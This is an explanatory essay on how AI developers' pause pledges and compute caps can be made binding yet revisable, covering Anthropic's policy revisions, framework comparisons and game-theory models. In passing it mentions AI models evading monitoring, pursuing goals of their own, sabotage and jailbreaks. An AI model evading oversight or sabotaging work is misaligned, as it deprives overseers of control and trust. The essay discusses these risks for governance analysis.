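# Reviewable binding commitments for AI developers: review triggers, sunset clauses and reopening conditions

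## What makes a commitment binding and what lets it change

A binding commitment is a pledge whose maker faces legal or other adverse consequences for breaking it, and cannot simply waive them. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have pledged to stop or slow their work under certain conditions, and researchers have proposed stricter pledges for companies and states. Two common forms are the pause commitment, a pledge to stop training or deploying AI models either immediately or when a stated event occurs, and the compute cap, an upper limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. With both, it is difficult to hold the maker to its word while leaving a way to correct the pledge if it proves wrong.

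### Developers, training compute and the case for a limit

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable current AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of how a developer makes such a model. The developer builds a large computer and uses it to "pretrain" a model on a very large body of data, adjusting the model until it predicts the next piece of text well. It then applies further techniques, such as extra training on chosen examples, to draw out the model's latent abilities.

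Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. A training run of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) would take ten thousand chips about 116 days if each chip performed 10^15 operations a second without a break. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that more compute in the initial training still makes models more capable, though improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply afterwards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists data and algorithms alongside compute as the main drivers of progress. To account for better algorithms, analysts use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency of training methods since a base year. If the methods of 2028 need half as much calculation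 as those of 2026 for the same result, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2028 amounts to 2 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute on a 2026 base.

The main reason for a company to limit the AI models it sells, despite its commercial interests, is to allow time to manage their risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower improvement of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His concerns include loss of control over AI systems and their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Another reason, drawn from Pachocki's essay, is that a developer may learn what a model can do only once the model exists. OpenAI can measure how well a model predicts text, but it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of prediction. Over 1,000 employees of frontier developers also signed an open letter, cited in *How to pace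 the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing", which Lifland and colleagues take to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability arrive.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that broad restrictions would forgo benefits of AI, which is why most proposals for a limit also envisage its end. A developer that holds back alone may also fall behind its rivals. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 and said that this hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026). The company also argues that a developer acting alone cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too, the news site Diario TI reported in *OpenAI propone limitar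 cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026). This is one argument for making pledges binding, because a developer will hold back more readily if it can count on the others to do the same.

Many pledges are if-then commitments, which require a developer to adopt specified safeguards, or to halt, if a model reaches a specified capability. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, gives an example. If a model could advise a malicious novice well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. If the developer cannot manage this, it may neither deploy nor keep the model. Developers usually put such commitments into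 a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and how they will respond. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most risk management remains voluntary.

A compute cap is cruder, since it limits an ingredient rather than the danger itself, but it is easy to adjust. In the scheme that Finke considers, the parties raise the cap in steps as they meet agreed conditions, and a high enough cap amounts to ending the agreement. He points out that even a cap below the compute in common use would not halt progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on how a company divides its computing budget, rather than the usual cap on the size of a model's training run. Their cap would shift compute away from capabilities research, and they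 roughly estimate that setting it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve their successors) by a year.

### Where the binding force comes from

A developer can withdraw an announcement for nothing unless somebody else can make the withdrawal expensive. That power has four main sources.

- **Reputation.** A developer that breaks its word may lose the trust of customers, recruits, investors and officials.
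- **Contract.** The other party can sue for compensation and, in some cases, for an order that the developer perform what it promised.
- **Statute or court order.** The state can fine a developer that breaks a statute or bar it from an activity, and a court can punish disobedience to its order as contempt.
- **Treaty.** A state in breach may face sanctions or a referral to the United Nations Security Council, and the other parties may stop complying.

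A treaty binds states, so a government that accepts a compute cap must still impose it on its own companies, normally by statute.

The list is not a ranking from weak to strong. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an AI treaty and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Some authors imagine a tougher arrangement in which each party holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt their work by withholding it, but Finke does not rely on this. On his assumptions, a treaty between strong states binds them largely through reputation, as a blog post binds a company, though with more at stake and more people watching.

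It is hard to say how much companies care about their reputation. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), thinks they care a good deal. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice, though he is an interested party. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), grants that the effect exists but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), Amodei does not think reputation is enough and wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

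The source of a commitment's binding force determines who can punish a breach, but a company can avoid breaching even a statute if its terms are easy to game. Amodei's proposed law would require developers to assess the risks of their models. Mowshowitz supports the requirement but cannot see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game.

### The parts of a pledge

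Suppose a developer announces, "We will train no model above 10^26 FLOP until we can monitor such models safely." The developer has not said who will judge the monitoring, what happens if nobody does, or whether it may change the commitment, so the promise is less firm than it sounds. The table gives a fuller version, with terms invented for illustration.

| Element | What it settles | Term in the invented pledge |
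|---|---|---|
| Obligation | What the maker must do or refrain from doing | "We will train no model above 10^26 FLOP (the cap)." |
| Scope | Whom and what the obligation covers | "The cap applies to us, our subsidiaries and anyone who trains a model for us. All stages of training count." |
| Duration | When the obligation starts and how long it runs | "The cap starts on 1 January 2027 and runs in periods of two years." |
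| Review trigger | The date or event that obliges someone to re-examine the commitment, without itself changing it | "The panel re-examines the cap in the last three months of each period." |
| Decider | Who judges whether a trigger or condition has occurred | "The panel has three members. We appoint one, and two universities appoint the others." |
| Default rule | What happens to the commitment if a review ends without agreement or never takes place | "If the panel reaches no decision, the cap stays for another period." |
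| Reopening condition | A stated fact that, once shown, entitles a party to have the terms reconsidered | "If we show that a competitor has trained a model above the cap, the panel must reconsider these terms within 60 days." |
| Resumption condition | A stated fact that someone must show before halted work may restart or a cap may rise | "The panel may raise the cap once our monitoring catches 99 of 100 staged attempts by a model to evade it." |
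| Exit clause | Whether a party may leave, and with what notice, reasons or cost | "We may leave after four months' notice, with published reasons." |
| Remedy | What follows a breach | "If we exceed the cap without leaving, we delete the model and forfeit $500 million that a bank holds for this purpose." |

An example shows how some of these terms differ. The review trigger starts the panel's review in October 2028, whatever has happened by then. If a competitor trains a larger model in March 2027, the reopening condition entitles the developer to an early hearing, at which the panel may change the terms or keep them. The resumption condition lets the panel raise the cap under the existing terms once the monitoring passes its test. Finke calls this a relaxation condition, and uses "termination condition" for one that ends the agreement.

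The exit clause limits what the remedy can deter. A developer that wants a larger model can breach the pledge and lose $500 million, or it can give notice, publish its reasons and wait four months (the period that Finke recommends for a treaty). It will presumably wait, accepting the delay and whatever the published reasons do to its reputation. The $500 million in the last row therefore deters only a developer that is in a great hurry or hopes to hide the run.

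If only the default rule changes, from "the cap stays for another period" to "the cap lapses", the pledge acquires a sunset clause, a term under which the commitment lapses on a set date unless it is renewed. Suppose the three members of the panel cannot agree in December 2028. Under the original wording, the developer is still bound by the cap on 1 January 2029 and needs the panel's consent to go higher. Under the new wording, it may train a model of any size from that date, and the people who want a cap need the panel's consent. The change also affects who gains from causing a deadlock, because the developer's own appointee can now end the cap if he can keep the other two from agreeing. A third version, "if the panel reaches no decision, we decide", lets the developer revise the pledge whenever the panel fails to act. The obligation, figure and remedy are identical in all three versions,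 and readers could not tell them apart from a press release that quoted only the first row of the table.

### Too easy to change, or too hard

A pledge that its maker can change at will gives others little to rely on. It still has some value, because it shows what the maker currently intends and a public retreat may be embarrassing. The best-known example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Karnofsky described it in 2024, it included a commitment to pause, and the company has since revised the policy.

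The opposite risk is that a pledge nobody can change may bind its maker after the reasons for it have gone. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A measure that works at first may also stop working. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Computing power keeps growing during the pause even if both sides comply, so the later a side secretly broke the pause, the less time it would need to reach the frozen frontier. In the paper's model, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years in, even though the capability gap is unchanged. The exact figures depend on the model, but inspections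 that gave ample warning in the first month could well come too late by the twenty-fourth.

Finke raises another possibility, that a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking the states inside it. A rigid cap would then hold back only the states that had agreed to be careful. He also warns that states are more likely to cheat if they see no lawful way out, in which case a rigid cap would not secure compliance.

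People who accept both dangers still disagree about the remedy. Some would let the developer revise its own pledge, usually on condition that it does so in public. Others would make the pledge hard to change, for instance by entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to repeal than it was to adopt. Others would end the pledge on a fixed date unless someone renews it, or keep it in force until someone shows that stated conditions hold. Proposals can combine these remedies. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for going further, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

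In early December 2026, developers' newest pledges were still voluntary, as was the September White House accord. On 30 November, Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, who rejects a full pause, presented the delay as an experiment and not a permanent commitment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people but, according to Diario TI, named no first limit, no verifier and no consequence for a breach. Amodei wanted the law to set the terms, while OpenAI wanted developers to set them by agreement.

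## Pledges that the developer may revise

The least demanding way to keep a pledge correctable is to let the developer revise it. The developer writes the terms, follows them while it thinks they are right, and publishes a new version when it no longer does. Safety frameworks generally work this way. Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest defence of this arrangement. He helped devise if-then commitments in 2023 and later, at Anthropic, led the rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that removed its commitment to pause.

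### If-then commitments as a prototype

Karnofsky expected from the start that developers would rewrite their commitments. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he called the work "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and safeguards of the time could look ill-conceived within a year or two. In his example timeline, companies and governments would publish voluntary commitments for a year or two and learn which were practical. Industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulators could then write the successful commitments into law. He did not expect voluntary pledges to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he wanted the eventual rules to be stricter than what developers would choose for themselves.

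Even a draft commitment is useful. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can sign the same text, because its expensive requirements apply only if the capability appears. The commitment also helps the company plan. If the company expects a model to reach the named capability in two years, it knows which safeguards must be ready by then and can hire accordingly.

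Karnofsky also saw that such pledges might slow down the wrong companies, since only careful developers would keep them. He suggested an "escape clause" that would let a developer stop keeping its pledges once a developer that wasn't keeping such pledges was close to building more capable models. In 2024 he hoped this would not happen soon, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in if-then commitments.

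Some of that year's frameworks were firmer than others. OpenAI's allowed the company to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower on a four-step scale, and to deploy it only if that risk was "medium" or lower. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", which gave it the option of continuing.

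### Karnofsky's case against hard commitments

By February 2026 Karnofsky wished that the first version of Anthropic's policy had not so strongly implied a promise to pause unilaterally. He objected partly because developers had written their thresholds before the science existed to apply them. In May 2025 Anthropic activated protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) because it could no longer argue convincingly that its model would be of little help to novices seeking chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, after considerable work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The rule "if the model is dangerous, stop" depends on the danger becoming evident at some point. Karnofsky now expected a long period of unclear evidence, in which a company that stopped at the first sign of danger would be unable to convince anybody else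 that it had good reason to.

Karnofsky also thought that a rule could force the wrong action. People at Anthropic took the old policy to mean that, at the next levels of capability, the company would have to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against state-backed thieves. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky could see no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. A company in that position has a motive to find that its models are still below the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, lists this perverse incentive among the justifications for the rewrite, since it could give outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

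Karnofsky did credit the old policy with one partial success. The policy set a goal of making models resist "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) on certain weapons topics. The work needed help from departments with other priorities, and he believed Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without the policy. He concluded that a public target does the most good when it is ambitious but achievable.

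His remaining argument was that some companies not far behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity. They would find it easier to raise money and recruit, while Anthropic would look alarmist and lose some of the standing that lets a leading company propose a slowdown to everyone. He thought that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he had very little confidence that he could specify them in advance, so he did not want the company to commit to a unilateral pause.

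These arguments support different conclusions. If the thresholds were premature and the targets out of reach, a developer could still bind itself to better thresholds and nearer targets. If a rule may force the wrong action, someone should have the power to relax it, but that person need not work for the developer. Only the argument about rivals counts against a unilateral commitment to pause itself, and it depends on how close the rivals are and how they would respond. Karnofsky was also defending the discretion of his own employer, which loses revenue when it pauses.

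### What Anthropic's policy said about pausing

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy made only a narrow exception for the actions of rivals. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it.

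Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote widened the exception. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance and lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) records that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the effect on safety minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

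Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that would need them. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights. The exclusion for insiders, which had covered only highly sophisticated ones working for a state, now covered all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Anthropic's reason was that the dangers in question did not mainly come from stolen weights.

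Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective from 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. The company argued that if one developer paused and the rest continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of others, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved security strong enough to keep out state-level thieves to the industry list, and wrote of the recommendations on that list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

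A duty to delay remains in an appendix on competitors, and it applies in two cases. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to do so, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic must then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

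The table compares the old and new duties for a very capable model that Anthropic cannot show to be safe.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close | Pause | Delay until it can make the safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All close rivals can make strong safety arguments | Pause | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
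| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, or lower its own safeguards and press the government to act | No duty to delay, but a duty to publish its reasoning |
| The evidence is unclear | Pause, unless it judges that the exception for rivals applies | Use its best judgement |

The last two rows cover a close race, which is what Anthropic was preparing for. The company concedes in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The old policy's commitment to pause still applied when there was such doubt, whereas the new policy requires a delay only if there is clear or strong evidence. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones, but it now starts from a lower level and strengthens its safeguards if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

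Anthropic's board of directors could amend the policy before the rewrite and still can. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. Anthropic must publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in a changelog, so outsiders may learn of a change only on the day it takes effect. Nobody outside the company's governance has to approve the change.

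### Roadmaps and risk reports

In place of the pause, version 3.0 introduced two kinds of public document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment (making models act as their developers intend), safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will publicly grade its own progress. It may change the goals, though it will "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it has failed to meet them. By April 2026, the company reported that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Meeting these two goals is weak evidence of how well the roadmap would hold up if a goal threatened a product.

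A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The company must describe the dangers and safeguards, estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that others already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The company must then also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

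The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. An outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Even then, the reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive after the decision. Version 3.2, of April 2026, improved on this by letting the trust request an outside review and giving it a say in choosing the reviewers.

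Anthropic has also changed the definitions on which its duties depend. In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, sets a corresponding threshold that can be met in either of two ways. Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled, or soon will, relative to both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. The new definition may well be better. But the duty to delay when Anthropic is ahead applies only to highly capable models, so redefining the term can bring that duty forward or put it off without changing the clause that contains it.

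Version 3.1 made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. But in a close race, the policy gives nobody grounds to insist on a pause.

### What other developers have promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first assessed most of the criteria, another first assessed those on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would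 have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor had already written down.

One criterion was whether a company had a clear policy to halt development if its safeguards proved insufficient. No company scored above 50%, a mark that stands for partial coverage with important gaps. Four reached it:

- **OpenAI** committed to halting further development at its critical thresholds, but did not deal with withdrawing a model already in use.
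- **Anthropic**, under version 2.2, committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about deployment.
- **Meta** committed to stopping if its safeguards failed, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which makes the danger relative to what other models can already do.
- **xAI** wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

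The other eight, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, scored 25% or less. Yet ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether a model may proceed. Companies seem more willing to say who will decide than to say when a model must not proceed. The scores measure only what companies had written, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. They also predate version 3.0, which removed the commitment that had earned Anthropic its 50%.

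OpenAI's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's both contained "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company judge its safeguards against those of its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival already had the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Stelling and colleagues attribute Google DeepMind's flexibility to discretionary wording. The company listed safeguards against misuse that it "may include" once a model reached a critical level, and provisions that "may be updated if deemed necessary".

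Marginal-risk clauses can weaken safeguards across several companies when each cites the others' releases. Suppose two developers have the same safeguards and one releases a model without a costly filter. The other can then cite that release to drop its own filter, which leaves the first with no reason to restore the one it left out. Each can truthfully say that it has added little to the existing risk, though together they have raised it. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening. Version 3.0 also includes a provision meant to strengthen safeguards, which requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at comparable cost, but does not require it to delay a model in the meantime.

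### Revision when the pledge begins to cost something

The main objection to revisable pledges is that developers will revise them exactly when they become hard to keep. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are far from the threshold. Once they are close, the developer has a product to sell, rivals to worry about and the power to amend the promise. Some critics of version 3.0 accuse Anthropic of breaking its word in this way.

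The dates lend the objection some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, the policy would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic likewise narrowed ASL-3 security in May 2025, the month those protections first took effect.

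Still, a bad rule and a good but burdensome one would probably come up for revision at about the same time, because few people examine a rule closely until it is about to apply to them. Karnofsky said that the rewrite corrected design flaws and that he would have liked it much sooner. Some of the changes also added obligations. Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on the day of that announcement. Its Risk Reports then extended regular public assessment to models that it uses only internally. But the company gave up a general duty to stop, and these additions only require it to explain itself.

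Defenders of revisable pledges reply that a developer will hesitate to weaken a safeguard if it must publish each change with its reasons and report regularly on the risks it is taking. Karnofsky saw some of this inside Anthropic. After the company published an account of its ASL-3 protections, colleagues considering a change would point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Unlike a strict rule, a disclosure requirement also lets a company admit to a high risk without obliging itself to shut down a project.

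Williams and Freund largely accept this reply. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. They think dropping the promise openly was better. The loss troubled them less than it did others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Karnofsky granted that keeping the old policy until the company needed the exception would not obviously have been wrong.

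The reply is most convincing for changes that outsiders can check. Anyone can compare two versions of the policy, and most people could tell if a Risk Report was missing. The reply is weaker where the developer supplies both the evidence and the explanation. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. The yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could follow every step and still make a reckless decision. Elsewhere, readers may not learn that a text has changed. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without a clear justification.

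Publishing reasons can also reduce the damage a revision does to a developer's reputation. Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably after studying it. That is how the process should work if the reasons were good, but a developer could also win readers over with bad reasons that are well written. They also doubt that a report admitting an unacceptable risk but defending deployment would cause as much alarm as breaking a promise to pause. The threat of reputational damage is most of what holds a developer to this kind of pledge, and it may therefore be weakest for the most important decision, whether to deploy despite an unacceptable risk.

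A legislature can penalize developers for breaking their pledges and still let them write the pledges. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and, according to Stelling and colleagues, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. Such fines make it more expensive to depart from the published text, but they also give the developer a reason to promise less. The fines may not apply to the promises discussed here, because Anthropic covers its statutory duties in a separate compliance framework and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

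## Pledges that are hard to change

If a developer will want to revise its pledge just when keeping it becomes a burden, one option is to take away its power to make revisions. The developer then loses some freedom to respond to new evidence, but other people gain a reason to rely on its word. Economists have long argued that giving up freedom in this way can benefit even the party that gives it up.

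### Why anyone would tie their own hands

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so he will not believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. The buyer gains by making his own options worse, because the seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

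In Schelling's example, a house buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. The bet works only if the seller can see it and nobody can cancel it, and Schelling points out that contracts can often be cancelled. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a small sum to release the buyer. A developer's pledge could have the same weakness. If the developer must pay a charity $500 million for training too large a model, the charity receives nothing while the developer complies, so it might waive the penalty for $50 million. Schelling suggests betting with so many people that negotiating with them all would cost too much. A person can also stake his reputation, but then both the promise and the outcome have to be public, because a secret training run wouldn't damage a developer's reputation.

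Schelling's buyer gains at the seller's expense, but a pause pledge is supposed to leave both developers better off. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) offers an argument closer to that case. In one example, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, and its best plan is to build no dams there. If people believed it would stick to this plan, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are built, the government will prefer to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best in advance is one that its maker will later want to abandon.

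The government in this example considers the whole future each time it decides, but it still has a problem because people act early on what they expect it to do later. The best advance plan accounts for how the later policy affects those early actions. By the time the government chooses the later policy, the early actions are in the past, so it no longer considers that effect. This conflict between the plan and the later choice does not depend on bad government. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it can arise even in a society of identical households.

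Karnofsky's case for revisable pledges rested largely on not knowing which thresholds and safeguards make sense. Kydland and Prescott find that discretion does worse than a rule even when the policymaker knows the effects of its actions. Both arguments can be right, since a pledge may need to change as knowledge improves even if time inconsistency is a reason not to leave the change to its maker. Kydland and Prescott's framework also allows a rule to depend on anything people can observe, so a developer could bind itself and still state in advance which new facts would alter its obligations.

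### Two developers and one pledge

Suppose two developers, a leader and a follower, must each choose whether to restrain their work or race. The invented numbers show how much each developer values each outcome.

| | Follower restrains | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader restrains** | Leader 3, follower 3 | Leader 1, follower 2 |
| **Leader races** | Leader 4, follower 0 | Leader 2, follower 1 |

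This follower does best by copying the leader, but the leader gains a point by racing whatever the follower does. If the leader publishes a revisable pledge of restraint and the follower believes it, the leader will want to revise the pledge and race for a payoff of 4. The follower can predict this, so it races too, and the leader gets 2. If the leader makes a pledge it cannot revise, the follower can safely hold back, and both get 3. A penalty of more than one point for breaking the pledge would also work, because racing alone would then be worth less than 3 to the leader.

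If the follower instead has the same payoffs as the leader, it gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both restrain, 2 if both race and 1 for restraining alone. It will therefore race whatever the leader does. The same binding pledge then leaves the leader with 1 instead of the 2 it would get unbound, and raises the follower's payoff from 2 to 4.

Much of the dispute over whether a company should pause alone is about how its rivals would respond. Supporters argue that a company that gives up a great deal by pausing sends a credible signal of danger. Karnofsky expects some of Anthropic's rivals to keep racing regardless. OpenAI's account of its own September pause fits his view, although a company that has just paused has reasons to emphasise what it gave up.

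A leader that is unsure whether the follower will copy it can calculate how confident it needs to be. Let p be the probability that the follower copies the leader. The binding pledge is then worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, while staying unbound is worth 2 whether or not the follower would copy. The pledge is the better choice only if p is above one half. If restraining alone were worth 0 instead of 1, p would have to exceed two thirds. These payoffs are the leader's own, and the public might want the leader to pledge at a lower p because it would bear much of the harm from a reckless race.

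The leader can avoid most of this gamble by pledging to hold back if the follower does and to race otherwise. A follower with the same payoffs then has to choose between 3 for joint restraint and 2 for an open race, so it holds back and both get 3. The pledge still has to be binding, because once the follower holds back, the leader could get 4 by racing. The leader must also be able to detect racing in time to respond, because a follower that can race in secret gets 4 and leaves the leader with 1.

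A conditional pledge cannot help if the follower prefers an open race to joint restraint. Karnofsky may have such companies in mind when he denies that the present situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by racing but both would prefer that neither did. Against such a rival, the leader races and receives a payoff of 2. It loses nothing by pledging, but the pledge restrains neither company. Anthropic's 2026 policy has some duties that depend on rivals' conduct, but Anthropic judges whether those duties apply.

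### A model of pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models voluntary pledges in a longer race, in which two developers compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff in each round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer gives up nothing and, in the main simulations, advances at speed 1.5, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

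The probability of disaster determines whether there is a problem to solve. The paper's formulas imply that, at a speed of 1.5, developers choose unsafe development if the probability is below about 33%, and that this is better for them as a group. Above about 78%, they choose safety without outside pressure. In the "dilemma zone" between these figures, developers tend to be unsafe even though the group would do better if everyone were safe.

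In one study's model, two developers can agree to be safe before they race, and the agreement holds only if both accept it. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution can slow down the developer that broke it. A developer that punishes the other also loses some speed. Developers that decline to sign face no penalty. The study simulated a population of 100 developers who tended to copy whichever strategies earned more, and calculated how common each strategy became in the long run.

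Han and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which developers could punish any unsafe conduct, even if no one had promised to be safe. When punishment was effective and punishers lost little by it, it suppressed risk-taking even where the risk was low and the group benefited from speed. With voluntary agreements, developers who openly took risks prevailed where the risk was low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers signed the agreement, acted safely only if the other side had also signed, and punished those who signed and then cheated. Unsafe conduct there was less common than under general punishment for most of the penalties they tried. An outside institution produced similar results. But when punishers lost as much as those they punished, some developers who signed and then cheated survived.

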